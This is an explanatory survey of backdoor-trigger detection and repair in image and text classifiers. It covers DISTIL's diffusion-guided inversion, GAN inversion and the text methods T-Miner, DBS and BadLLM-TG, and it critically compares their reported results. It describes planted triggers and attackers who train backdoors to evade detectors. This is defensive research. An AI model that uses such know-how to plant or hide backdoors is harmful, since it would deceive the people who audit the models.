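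Generation runs the steps in reverse, starting from pure noise, $x_T$. At each step, the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image, $x_{t-1}$, from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ and variance $\Sigma_\theta(x_t)$ come from the network's prediction. The final image, $x_0$, usually resembles the training pictures without being a copy of any of them.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to steer this process towards a chosen class $y$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next image given the class is proportional to

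$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\cdot p(y\mid x_{t-1})$$

The first factor comes from the diffusion model and the second from the classifier. Over the short range of a single step, the logarithm of the second factor is close to a straight line with some slope $g$. For a single pixel $x$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the product is then

$$e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\cdot e^{gx}\ \propto\ e^{-(x-\mu-\sigma^2 g)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

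This is the same bell curve with its centre moved by $\sigma^2 g$. For the whole image, the rule becomes

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t) + s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),\ \Sigma_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $s=1$, a slope of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the centre moves by 0.05, or half a standard deviation. Late in the process, when the standard deviation might be 0.01, the same slope moves it by only a twentieth of one. The classifier therefore tends to have most influence early on, while the image is still mostly noise.

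With $s=1$, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images didn't look like that class. Raising $s$ to 10 brought the probability close to 100% and produced convincing corgis. However, recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. This is a real drawback for an auditor who wants many different candidate triggers.

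### Steering with a classifier that never trained on noise

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images because it has to classify $x_t$ at every step. A suspect model is normally trained only on clean images. Ho and Salimans (2022) conclude in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that, for this reason, an existing classifier generally can't be plugged in.

One workaround is to estimate the finished picture from the current noisy one,

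$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and to run the classifier on that estimate. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) warns that the resulting gradient can be misaligned, since the estimate is not the picture that the process will eventually produce. According to *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026), methods that guide with an ordinary classifier often get weak or misaligned gradients, especially at high noise, which is also where guidance moves the image most.

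Ho and Salimans also point out that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. This is a problem for trigger inversion, where the auditor uses the diffusion model to avoid adversarial patterns. Each guidance step pushes the image in the same direction as such an attack, so the denoising has to remove those patterns faster than the guidance adds them.

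### How DISTIL works

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, apply guided diffusion to trigger inversion. Their method takes two classes at a time, a source class whose images the trigger should redirect and a target class. It runs 50 denoising steps with GLIDE, an OpenAI image generator trained on about 64 million images. At each step it changes the mean to

$$\tilde\mu = \mu_\theta(x_t) + \Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\frac{f(y_{\text{tar}}\mid x_t)}{f(y_{\text{src}}\mid x_t)} + \lambda_1\eta_t$$

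where $f$ is the suspect model's probability, $y_{\text{tar}}$ and $y_{\text{src}}$ are the target and source classes, and $\eta_t$ is uniform random noise with strength $\lambda_1$.

In a standard classifier, the log ratio is the target's raw score minus the source's, so it doesn't depend on the other classes. Suppose the model gives an image a probability of 30% for the target, 0.1% for the source and 69.9% for a third class. The ratio is high, at 300, but the model would label the image as the third class. DISTIL therefore accepts a finished image only if the suspect model gives the target class a probability of at least 95%. Otherwise it starts again with fresh noise, up to five times.

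The extra noise $\eta_t$ is meant to disrupt adversarial patterns, which often depend on exact pixel values, while a trigger the model has learned should survive small random changes. The main formula in *DISTIL* keeps the noise at the same strength throughout, but the pseudocode in the supplement multiplies it by the step number, so the noise fades as the image sharpens. The pseudocode also sets the acceptance threshold at 90%.

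Having accepted a pattern $\delta$, DISTIL adds it to held-out images $x'$ of the source class and calculates

$$\text{Score}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(y_{\text{tar}}\mid x'+\delta) - f(y_{\text{src}}\mid x'+\delta)\big]$$

A source image that the model still classifies confidently and correctly contributes about −1. If the pattern makes the model assign 90% probability to the target class and 5% to the source class, the image contributes 0.85. If the pattern only ruins the image, so that the model picks a third class, the image contributes about 0. DISTIL takes the highest score over all pairs of classes, reports a backdoor if it exceeds a cutoff, and identifies that pair's target class as the attacker's.

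The phrase "data-free" in the full title applies only to the reconstruction, because the score needs held-out images. Mirzaei and colleagues follow common practice in allowing 1% of the clean data for scanning and repair. They also chose most of the method's settings using models from the training sets of TrojAI, the IARPA programme on backdoors. An auditor with one unfamiliar model would have to borrow those settings.

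In the published formulas, the suspect model receives the noisy $x_t$ directly. Mirzaei and colleagues justify this by saying that pretrained guided diffusion models have already learned to follow gradients. But Dhariwal and Nichol's method doesn't train the diffusion model to do this, and uses the gradient only during generation. DISTIL may work simply because a bold trigger is one of the few things a classifier might still respond to under heavy noise.

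The formulas also place no limit on the size of $\delta$, so a search for "stop" could draw a stop sign, just as an unrestricted U-Net could draw a truck. Laying that picture over a speed-limit sign might well change a clean model's prediction too. DISTIL depends on this effect being weaker in clean models than in backdoored ones, which Mirzaei and colleagues expect because an attacker's training ties the trigger to the target class whatever else is in the picture.

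### Detection results

On BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacked models, DISTIL classified an average of 88.5% of models correctly across eleven attacks and three datasets. BTI-DBF came second, about 7 percentage points behind. The collection had only one clean model for each architecture, so Mirzaei and colleagues added 100 clean models to the test.

The gap was smaller on TrojAI, which released its models in numbered rounds. DISTIL averaged 81.4% on six rounds of image classifiers. The table compares it with Neural Cleanse and two stronger methods, K-Arm and TRODO. Like Neural Cleanse, K-Arm optimises a trigger directly, but it spends more of its time on the classes that look most promising. TRODO alters unrelated images and checks how readily the suspect model starts to treat them as familiar, without reconstructing a trigger.

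| TrojAI round | DISTIL | K-Arm | TRODO | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 86.2 | 75.1 |
| 1 | 82.9 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 72.1 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 61.4 |
| 4 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 58.6 |
| 11 | 80.4 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 52.9 |

K-Arm did better than DISTIL in rounds 0, 1 and 3. TRODO did better than DISTIL in rounds 0 and 1 and came within two points of it in the next three. In round 2, which had 144 test models, DISTIL led TRODO by two models. DISTIL has the best average only because of round 11. Over the other five rounds, K-Arm averages 83.8%, TRODO 82.0% and DISTIL 81.7%.

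Round 11 is still an important exception. Its models have up to 130 classes and up to four triggers, some of which work only in a particular place or colour, and both rivals fell to nearly 60% while DISTIL stayed above 80%. (The main table calls these figures accuracy. The supplement gives the same six numbers as AUROC, the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. They are unlikely to be both.)

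DISTIL was least accurate on object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. For these, Mirzaei and colleagues added a second gradient that pushes the boxes towards a random corner of the picture. DISTIL's accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 37.0% to 54.3% for the eleven other methods. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an average of 96.3% for a method that doesn't reconstruct the trigger, but it used different models and attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

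DISTIL can detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger. In the three warp tests, it classified between 81.6% and 86.0% of the models correctly, even though it adds one fixed picture to every image, which cannot bend the image as a warp does. It must have found some other pattern to which the backdoored models were unusually sensitive.

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested how often the methods identified the target class on traffic signs. DISTIL did so about 72% of the time and BTI-DBF about 65%. BTI-DBF did far better in Xu and colleagues' own tests, but the models in those tests had only ten classes. In addition, Mirzaei and colleagues used only the triggers from each rival method, without its other components.

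To repair backdoored CIFAR-10 models, DISTIL fine-tuned them on correctly labelled images carrying the recovered pattern, together with 1% of the clean data. The average attack success rate fell to 8.6%. For a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels, fine-tuning with DISTIL's pattern lowered the rate to 9.0%, compared with 97.6% when using Neural Cleanse's pattern.

### Which part of DISTIL helped

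Mirzaei and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each part added on the same six rounds. The first row compares two versions that both had clean data for the reconstruction. The other rows compare each variant with the standard, data-free version.

| Part of the method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
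| Diffusion model instead of pixel search | 10.0 | 10.6 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 25.5 | 26.5 |
| Added uniform noise | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Settings tuned on TrojAI training models | 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Every pair of classes instead of one source per target | 5.1 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| GLIDE instead of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
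| GLIDE instead of a diffusion model trained on LSUN | 4.5 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The diffusion model made by far the largest difference, and its advantage was greatest in the two latest rounds. However, the pixel search it replaced was weak. Its accuracy, between 57.4% and 74.5%, was about the same as Neural Cleanse's and 4.3 to 18.8 points below K-Arm's. The ablation shows that a diffusion model improves on a plain pixel search with the same objective, but not that searching over pixels is the wrong approach.

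In every round, the added noise helped, but tuning the settings helped more. Supplying clean images for the reconstruction raised accuracy by another 0.7 to 3.5 points, so the data-free version is only slightly less accurate.

The fourth row is for a shortcut called Fast DISTIL. A model with $K$ classes has $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of source and target, or 16,770 when $K$ is 130. Fast DISTIL tries only one source for each target, the class whose average features are least similar. In round 11 this cut the average time per model from 14.4 hours to 0.2. Mirzaei and colleagues say the shortcut keeps the same detection power, but their figures show a loss of 2.3 to 5.6 points. That loss may be acceptable for a first pass through many models, given the time saved.

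The generator in the last row was pretrained on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and a few kinds of object, including bedrooms, horses and cats. The TrojAI models in the early rounds classify synthetic traffic signs, and many of their triggers are coloured polygons. Even so, the LSUN version beat the pixel search in all six rounds, without the clean data that the pixel search had. Training on subjects like bedrooms is unlikely to have helped in itself, so the benefit probably came mostly from favouring more general image properties, such as similar neighbouring pixels and connected edges.

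### The trade-off with the generator prior

*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) adjusted images by gradient descent to excite chosen neurons in an image classifier. Without constraints, this produced nonsensical high-frequency patterns closely related to adversarial examples. A pretrained diffusion model gives such patterns a low probability, so a search that uses it as a prior has to find something else that excites the target class, and in a backdoored model the trigger is a good candidate.

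Olah and colleagues ordered possible constraints from weak to strong. Blurring and small random shifts of the image are weak constraints that suppress noise but still allow strange pictures. Learned priors are the strongest and give the most photographic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the prior.

This is a serious difficulty for an auditor. Following Ho and Salimans, guidance towards a target class $t$ draws images approximately from

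$$\tilde p(x)\ \propto\ p(x)\cdot f(t\mid x)^s$$

where $p(x)$ is the diffusion model's own preference. Take two images that both pass a 95% acceptance test. Their values of $f$ differ by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Even with $s=10$, the second factor can favour one over the other by no more than 1.67. Between a plausible photograph and a white square on a grey background, $p(x)$ may differ by many orders of magnitude. The suspect model decides which images pass, but the diffusion model largely decides which of those the auditor gets.

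DISTIL's version is less extreme. Its ratio also divides by the source probability, which can keep falling after the target probability has passed 95%, so the suspect model has more influence on the final picture. According to the supplement to *DISTIL*, the patterns the method produced from clean models also looked like noise. This is some evidence that the prior doesn't make every result look meaningful, but it fits badly with the claim by Mirzaei and colleagues that their search is confined to realistic images.

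A more transparent option is to write the preference by hand. The image-classifier chapter of *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* describes TopoTrigger, a pixel search that penalises masks made of many separate pieces and encourages candidates with different shapes and colours. An auditor can tell exactly what this prior favours (compact patches), but it covers a narrower range of triggers. In Mirzaei and colleagues' comparison, a search with a topological prior scored between 53.6% and 74.7% on the TrojAI classifiers, well below DISTIL.

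### When the generator cannot draw the trigger

The second objection is that a generator may be unable to produce the planted trigger at all. The best evidence comes from Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*. They wanted to repair backdoored models without clean training data by retraining them on substitute images. They needed these images to be free of the trigger, because retraining on target-class images that contained it would strengthen the backdoor.

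They made the substitutes with a GAN trained on a different dataset from the suspect model's. The basic search looks for an input $z$ to the generator $G$ that minimises

$$\ell\big(y, f(G(z))\big) - D(G(z))$$

where $f$ is the suspect model, $y$ is the wanted class and $D$ is the discriminator's judgement of how real the image looks. Good looks turned out not to be enough. On traffic signs, images from a better generator had almost perfect visual quality, yet after repair the attack success rate was on average more than ten times higher than with real clean images.

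One reason was that small universal perturbations fooled the model more easily on these images, so a repair method that searches for the trigger could find such a perturbation instead. The triggers it synthesised averaged 41.4 in size on real images and 32.2 on images from the basic search. Chen, Zeng and colleagues therefore added two stability terms, which is why they call the method stabilised model inversion. One keeps the model's output steady when the image changes slightly, and the other keeps the loss steady when the model's weights change slightly. These terms raised the average size on the searched images to 39.2. In one test on traffic signs, they cut the attack success rate after repair from 10.06% to 5.90% and raised clean accuracy from 86.52% to 94.49%.

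They attacked traffic-sign models in several ways, including with a warp, and generated 100 images per class. To see whether the images contained triggers, they trained a separate classifier to recognise the triggers. It made no mistakes on held-out examples and found no triggers in the generated images.

In case the search had missed the triggers, Chen, Zeng and colleagues added the trigger to each finished image and continued adjusting the generator's input to bring its output closer to this poisoned version. The detection rate was still zero. It stayed at zero when 1% or 2% of the GAN's training images carried one of the triggers, and reached only 2% when half did.

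They also offer a theoretical explanation. A GAN is in equilibrium when neither the generator nor the discriminator can improve by changing alone. If a GAN trained on clean images often produced the trigger, the discriminator could learn to reject those images, and the generator would then do better by avoiding them. At equilibrium, the generator therefore produces the trigger with at most negligible probability. The proof assumes that the generator's output changes smoothly with its input and that very large inputs give meaningless pictures. It applies only to a GAN at equilibrium, which training may not reach.

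### Whether the two results conflict

Mirzaei and colleagues claim that their diffusion model uncovers patterns closely matching the planted triggers, while Chen, Zeng and colleagues find that a clean generator doesn't produce them. The two groups used different searches and different tests, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

Searching through a GAN's inputs can return only images that the GAN can generate. In DISTIL, the gradient and the added noise act on the image itself at every step, so the search can move away from what the diffusion model would normally produce. The prior makes some patterns harder to reach but excludes none. GLIDE's training set was also large and general, and more likely than a set of traffic signs to contain plain coloured shapes. DISTIL only has to generate the pattern, whereas the GAN would have had to generate a sign with the trigger on top.

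The tests also measured different things. Chen, Zeng and colleagues looked for the planted trigger and would have missed an effective trigger that looked different. Mirzaei and colleagues mainly measured whether the model was backdoored, what its target was and whether repair worked, and a method can succeed at all three with a trigger other than the planted one. Their evidence that DISTIL's patterns look like the planted triggers is a set of example pictures. DISTIL could have found the planted patch in some models and an unrelated effective trigger in others, and the accuracy figures would look the same. Running a trigger detector like the one Chen, Zeng and colleagues used on DISTIL's patterns would show how often each happens.

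An auditor can reduce the risk by comparing generators with different priors. If diffusion models trained on different pictures and a plain pixel search all produce the same corner patch, the patch probably comes from the suspect model. If each produces a different kind of picture, the differences more likely come from the priors. This check would still miss a trigger that none of the methods can produce.

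### Recent alternatives

DISTIL has no obvious successor among the detectors published in 2026. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) also reconstructs a trigger for each class, but it optimises the pixels directly, using about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's usual data. It limits how much any pixel may change instead of using a generator to produce a plausible picture.

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) checks whether an update to a model differs from ordinary fine-tuning. It reports an average accuracy of 0.95 in its own tests, 20 points above FeatureRE. Checking an update is a narrower task than inspecting a finished model of unknown history, and because the method doesn't search for a trigger, it gives the auditor no pattern to examine.

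Diffusion models can also carry backdoors, which are the subject of *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026). An auditor who downloads a diffusion model to inspect a suspect classifier relies on a second model that someone else trained.

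## How are trigger phrases generated for text classifiers?

In a text classifier, the trigger is usually a word or a short phrase. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film-review classifier with the planted trigger "screenplay". The classifier called one scathing review negative with 91% confidence, but inserting that word made it call the review positive with 95% confidence.

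Methods designed for images can't find trigger phrases without modification, because one word can't be changed gradually into another. T-Miner avoids this problem by training a network to rewrite sentences. BadLLM-TG, a 2026 method, uses a large language model to propose the trigger.

### Why gradients stop at words

A network can't calculate with words directly, so it splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one in a table. This list is called the token's embedding. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains why the lookup stops a gradient search. The gradient reaches the embedding, but it can't pass back through the lookup to the choice of token. If the search changes the embedding anyway, the result will almost never match an entry in the table.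 Images don't have this problem, because a pixel made slightly brighter is still valid input.

Trying every possible phrase would take far too long. BERT, a widely used language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which gives about 28 trillion three-token phrases.

One solution is to search among blends of tokens,

$$e = \sum_j \alpha_j\, e(c_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

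where $e(c_j)$ is the embedding of token $c_j$. The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to 1, and the search adjusts the scores $w_j$, which can change gradually. But the classifier has only ever trained on real tokens, so its response to a blend is largely arbitrary. Shen and colleagues found blends that worked almost perfectly in a backdoored model and in a clean one.

The temperature $\lambda$ controls how close a blend is to a single token. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, the first gets 67% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. A search that starts at a low temperature gets stuck on real tokens that don't work as triggers. Shen and colleagues' method, DBS, therefore lowers the temperature in stages and raises it again whenever the loss is too high. It correctly classified 95.4% of the sentiment models in one TrojAI test set.

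The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes PICCOLO, which replaces the lookup with matrix multiplications and then adjusts the vector of an unknown word in sample sentences. Like DBS, PICCOLO optimises a phrase directly, without a generator.

### How T-Miner rewrites nonsense

T-Miner examines one source class and one target class at a time. It needs the suspect model's weights and vocabulary but no real text. Its inputs are nonsense sentences, each made of 15 words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

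The generator is a sequence-to-sequence model, in which an encoder compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and a decoder writes a new sentence from them. The design comes from style transfer, which changes one property of a text, such as its sentiment, while keeping most of the content. Azizi and colleagues first train the generator to reproduce 100,000 nonsense sentences. They then connect it to the suspect model, which labels 5,000 such sentences. Finally, they train the generator to rewrite sentences from the source class so that the suspect model assigns them to the target class.

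During this training, the decoder doesn't commit to a word at each position. It passes the classifier its probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which amounts to a blend of tokens, so the gradient can flow back. The generator minimises

$$L = \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_{\text{div}} L_{\text{div}}$$

with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.03. If $x$ is a nonsense sentence, $\hat{x}$ its rewrite, $f$ the suspect model and $t$ the target class, the three losses are

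$$L_R = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x,\hat{x})\big], \qquad L_C = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(t, f(\hat{x}))\big], \qquad L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_i \delta_i \log \delta_i$$

The reconstruction loss $L_R$ is low when the rewrite keeps the original words, and the classification loss $L_C$ is low when the model puts the rewrite in the target class. With only these two losses, the generator could make a different change to every sentence. A trigger works on all of them, so the diversity loss $L_{\text{div}}$ favours changes that many sentences share. It is the entropy of $\delta$, the material added across a batch, rescaled to sum to 1. If four sentences each gain one word, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, when the words are all different, and 0 when they are all the same.

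(The pseudocode in *T-Miner* leaves out the minus sign. Taken literally, it would reward variety, but Azizi and colleagues say plainly that they want less of it.)

The diversity loss matters despite its small weight. When Azizi and colleagues removed it, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models. For seven of those, the generator produced none of the planted words.

### From rewrites to candidate phrases

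After training, the generator rewrites 1,000 nonsense sentences from the source class. It now outputs actual words, using the most probable one at each position. The words in the rewrite that weren't in the original, kept in order, form a candidate trigger. In one sentence, the generator replaced "bernard" with "nail" and "whisky" with "suspense" and changed nothing else. This gave the candidate "nail suspense", which contains two of the three words in a planted phrase, "nail biting suspense".

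Taking only the most probable words misses some triggers, because one wrong choice affects the words after it. T-Miner therefore also varies each candidate one position at a time, trying the five most probable words there. This step reduced the number of backdoored models it missed from 25 of 240 to none.

T-Miner then removes candidates that don't work. It inserts each one at a random position in 200 nonsense sentences from the source class and keeps it if the model assigns at least 60% of the sentences to the target class. This test roughly predicts how well a candidate works on real text. Candidates that reached 60% on nonsense flipped the model's classification of 52% of real news articles in one task and 97% of real posts in a fake-news task.

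### Why flipping most inputs isn't enough

Universal adversarial perturbations can also pass this filter, and many of those in a clean sentiment classifier are easy to guess. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked single tokens by how strongly they pushed film reviews towards each class. In a clean model, "loves" ranked first for the positive class and "awful" for the negative.

T-Miner tries to separate planted trigger phrases from natural ones by examining the suspect model's last hidden layer, just before the model chooses a class. Azizi and colleagues hypothesize that a planted trigger produces unusual activations there, while natural phrases produce activations similar to those of other text from the target class.

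For comparison, T-Miner creates 1,000 random phrases that the model assigns to the target class, each about as long as the candidates. It records the last-layer activations for both groups, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and clusters them with DBSCAN, which groups points that have enough close neighbours and labels the rest as outliers. If any candidate is an outlier, T-Miner reports a backdoor.

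The comparison is somewhat biased against clean models. The generator optimises its candidates to push the classifier towards the target class as strongly as possible, while the comparison phrases are random words that happened to fall in that class. An exceptionally strong natural phrase could therefore stand out from them even in a clean model, and this seems to explain the false alarms.

### Results on 1,100 models

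Azizi and colleagues evaluated T-Miner on 1,100 models. Each model used either one of two recurrent designs, which read a text word by word, or a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The five tasks covered restaurant reviews, film reviews, hate speech, news topics and fake news. In the main test, T-Miner flagged all 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 240 clean ones.

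The reported accuracy of 98.75% equals the share of clean models that passed. Accuracy across all 480 models is 99.4%, so the reported figure slightly understates the result.

All three false alarms were restaurant-review models, and the phrases that caused them included "delicious wonderful perfect". "Delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive reviews in the training data. Azizi and colleagues call such words inherent triggers in the dataset. The description is reasonable, because the model learned to link the word to the class much as it would learn a planted trigger.

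T-Miner was less accurate on spam filters. It flagged 16 of the 40 clean models that Azizi and colleagues trained on a collection of emails. Even random changes to the input often alter these models' output, and Azizi and colleagues call detecting this fragility an "unexpected side-benefit". For an auditor checking whether someone tampered with a spam filter, though, the 16 flags are false positives, a rate of 40%.

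### How much of the phrase T-Miner recovers

T-Miner found at least one planted word in every backdoored model in the main test, but it seldom found the whole phrase unless the phrase was a single word. Each row of the table covers 60 models and shows how many of them had a given number of planted words recovered.

| Length of planted phrase | 1 word recovered | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
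| 1 word | 60 | – | – | – |
| 2 words | 44 | 16 | – | – |
| 3 words | 40 | 18 | 2 | – |
| 4 words | 41 | 17 | 2 | 0 |

Among the 180 models with a longer phrase, T-Miner recovered all of it in only 18.

One restaurant-review model had the planted trigger "white stuffed meatballs". The generator found "stuffed" and produced the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful", which flipped the model's label on 98% of the nonsense sentences. This phrase satisfies the losses well because the classification loss doesn't favor planted words. Once "stuffed" has partly shifted the model's prediction, an ordinary positive word like "wonderful" can shift it the rest of the way.

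The mixed phrase was enough to flag the model, but it is less useful for blocking the attacker's messages because the auditor can't tell which of its three words the attacker planted. Even an auditor who knew that the planted word was "stuffed" and that the trigger had three words would have about 243 million phrases left to consider, given this model's vocabulary of some 9,000 words. Common sense would shorten the list. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which presents a method for reading one trigger token from the weights of small language models, suggests testing the obvious completions.

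Li and colleagues' rankings help explain why a search drifts towards natural words. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a film-review classifier, where it worked every time. On its own, however, "seriously" ranked only 830th of roughly 30,000 tokens at pushing reviews towards the positive class, while words like "Effective" and "adept" ranked highest. A search that builds a phrase from the strongest single words would have discarded the planted phrase at the start.

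To fix this, they penalise any token that moves the model's internal activations in the same direction as genuine text from the target class. With this penalty, "seriously" rose to second place. Their search adds one token at a time to the 20 best candidates. It recovered 25 of 30 planted tokens in one set of ten models and all 30 in another. No rival method found more than 12 in either set.

This approach also has drawbacks. Unlike T-Miner, the search needs some clean examples, and it took about 23 hours for one fairly small model. The penalty also relies on attackers avoiding words typical of the target class. When Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger for the positive class, they detected none of the ten models. That attack was less selective, though, because other words of praise also set off the target behaviour much more often than usual.

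### Attackers who know the method, and independent tests

Azizi and colleagues also trained backdoored models designed to evade T-Miner. In most of these tests, T-Miner detected nearly all of the models. It did worst when the trigger phrases were made of very common words, detecting 125 of 150 models.

In 63 of those 125 models, the generator found none of the planted words. T-Miner flagged these models because some other phrase looked like an outlier, so the auditor would get a phrase that the attacker never used. It is unclear how many of them T-Miner would have flagged without the backdoor, although the low false-alarm rate in the main test suggests that the backdoor contributed to the result.

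Other groups got much worse results from T-Miner. Shen and colleagues ran it on 248 transformer sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored, and measured accuracies of 50% and 52% on two sets, no better than chance. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) reports accuracies between 54% and 67% on BERT models trained on four review datasets.

Both groups were comparing T-Miner with their own method, so they had little incentive to tune it, but they offer plausible explanations for its poor results. Shen and colleagues suspect that the generator doesn't scale to large transformers. *Attention Abnormality* points out that T-Miner was made for recurrent networks and needs a particular way of splitting text into tokens. Azizi and colleagues' transformer was tiny by comparison, with embeddings of 32 numbers. Their near-perfect score is good evidence that T-Miner works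 on the kinds of model they trained, but an auditor shouldn't expect it to do as well on BERT.

How an attacker trains the backdoor can also affect detection. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo et al., 2024) tested PICCOLO, DBS and a detector that examines weights. In most settings, these methods missed more backdoors when the training was gentler or more intensive than usual. The paper didn't test T-Miner, but the models T-Miner was tested on came from a single training recipe that aimed for an attack success rate close to 100%.

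### BadLLM-TG: revising a prompt instead of a network

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids sending gradients through text. Its generator is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large language model. The method keeps the generator's weights fixed and changes only the prompt, which tells the language model how to rewrite a text so that it carries the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. They first train a classifier on the whole set to get a backdoored model to study. Early in training, the model's confidence tends to swing widely on poisoned examples. The method takes the 5% of examples with the largest swings and treats their most common label as the target class.

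The language model then reads examples with that label and describes any pattern that might be a trigger. Zhang and colleagues call this the warm start. Next, the language model applies the pattern to texts from the other classes, and the backdoored classifier scores the results. The language model uses these scores to revise the prompt and tries again.

The score is the classifier's cross-entropy loss for the target class, averaged over the rewritten texts,

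$$R(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(\hat{y},\ f(G(x;p)))\big]$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $G$ the language model, $f$ the backdoored classifier and $\hat{y}$ the target class. A trigger that works makes this loss small. The published update rule nevertheless picks the prompt that maximises it, which would favour triggers that fail. Since another formula in *BadLLM-TG* minimises the same quantity, this is probably a slip in the notation.

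Zhang and colleagues illustrate the process with the trigger "cf". In the first round, the language model received two short film reviews, one of which contained "cf" after the words "a compelling yarn". It replied that an abbreviation like "cf" seemed to be a trait of these examples. In the second round, the classifier scored an ordinary review of a film about grief at 2.528 for one class and −2.87 for the other. In the third, the language model put "cf" at the start of the same review, and the scores became −2.701 and 3.044. These must be the classifier's raw scores rather than cross-entropy, which can't be negative. The probability of the second class therefore rose from about 0.5% to 99.7%.

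The exchange took 3,607 tokens, which costs very little. But the first example contained "cf", so the language model didn't have to invent it. It picked out the odd abbreviation from a film review and used the classifier to confirm that it mattered.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a language model can find a rare-word trigger like this one mostly by noticing the word, with little help from the classifier's scores. When they withheld those scores from the language model, the attack success rate left after repair rose by only 8 percentage points for rare-word triggers, compared with 58 for short sentences, 44 for a Biblical writing style and 71 for a particular sentence structure. The style and structure triggers show the main advantage of using a large language model as the generator. It can follow an instruction to rewrite a review in the style of the Bible, while T-Miner's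 list of added words can't express such a trigger.

### How well the repair works

BadLLM-TG uses the finished prompt to add the trigger to every training example, keeps the existing labels, and retrains the classifier on the original and altered sets together. The poisoned examples, which made up 20% of the training set in Zhang and colleagues' main tests, keep their wrong labels. At that rate, if the language model reproduces the trigger perfectly, two thirds of the examples containing it will have the correct label, whereas before they were all labeled as the target class. This makes the trigger a poor predictor of the label, so the retrained classifier should rely on it much less.

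Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93.29% to 14.29%. The best of the four rival defences left it at 27.98%. (The abstract of *BadLLM-TG* gives the average reduction as 76.2%, which doesn't match these figures. They imply a drop of 79 percentage points, or about 85% of the original rate.)

Average accuracy on clean text fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. Much of that loss came from one setting, film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, where accuracy fell from 90.55% to 70.26%. This is a severe loss, since guessing between two classes would get about half of a balanced test set right. The language model's rewrites may have changed the meaning of some reviews as well as their sentence structure, so that retraining attached labels that no longer matched. In the other eleven settings, the average loss was 1.7 points.

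The hate-speech results also need caution. After repair, three of the four classifiers had exactly the same clean accuracy, 89.54%, and so did three classifiers repaired by rival methods. One possible explanation is that all six put every clean text in the larger class, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the class sizes, so this is a guess.

### What the training set gives away

BadLLM-TG solves an easier problem than T-Miner does. It uses swings in confidence during training and shows poisoned examples to the language model, but an auditor who receives only the finished model has access to neither. With a poisoning rate of 20% and two balanced classes, roughly three in ten examples in the warm start's pool would contain the trigger, so a person might find "cf" by counting words in that pool.

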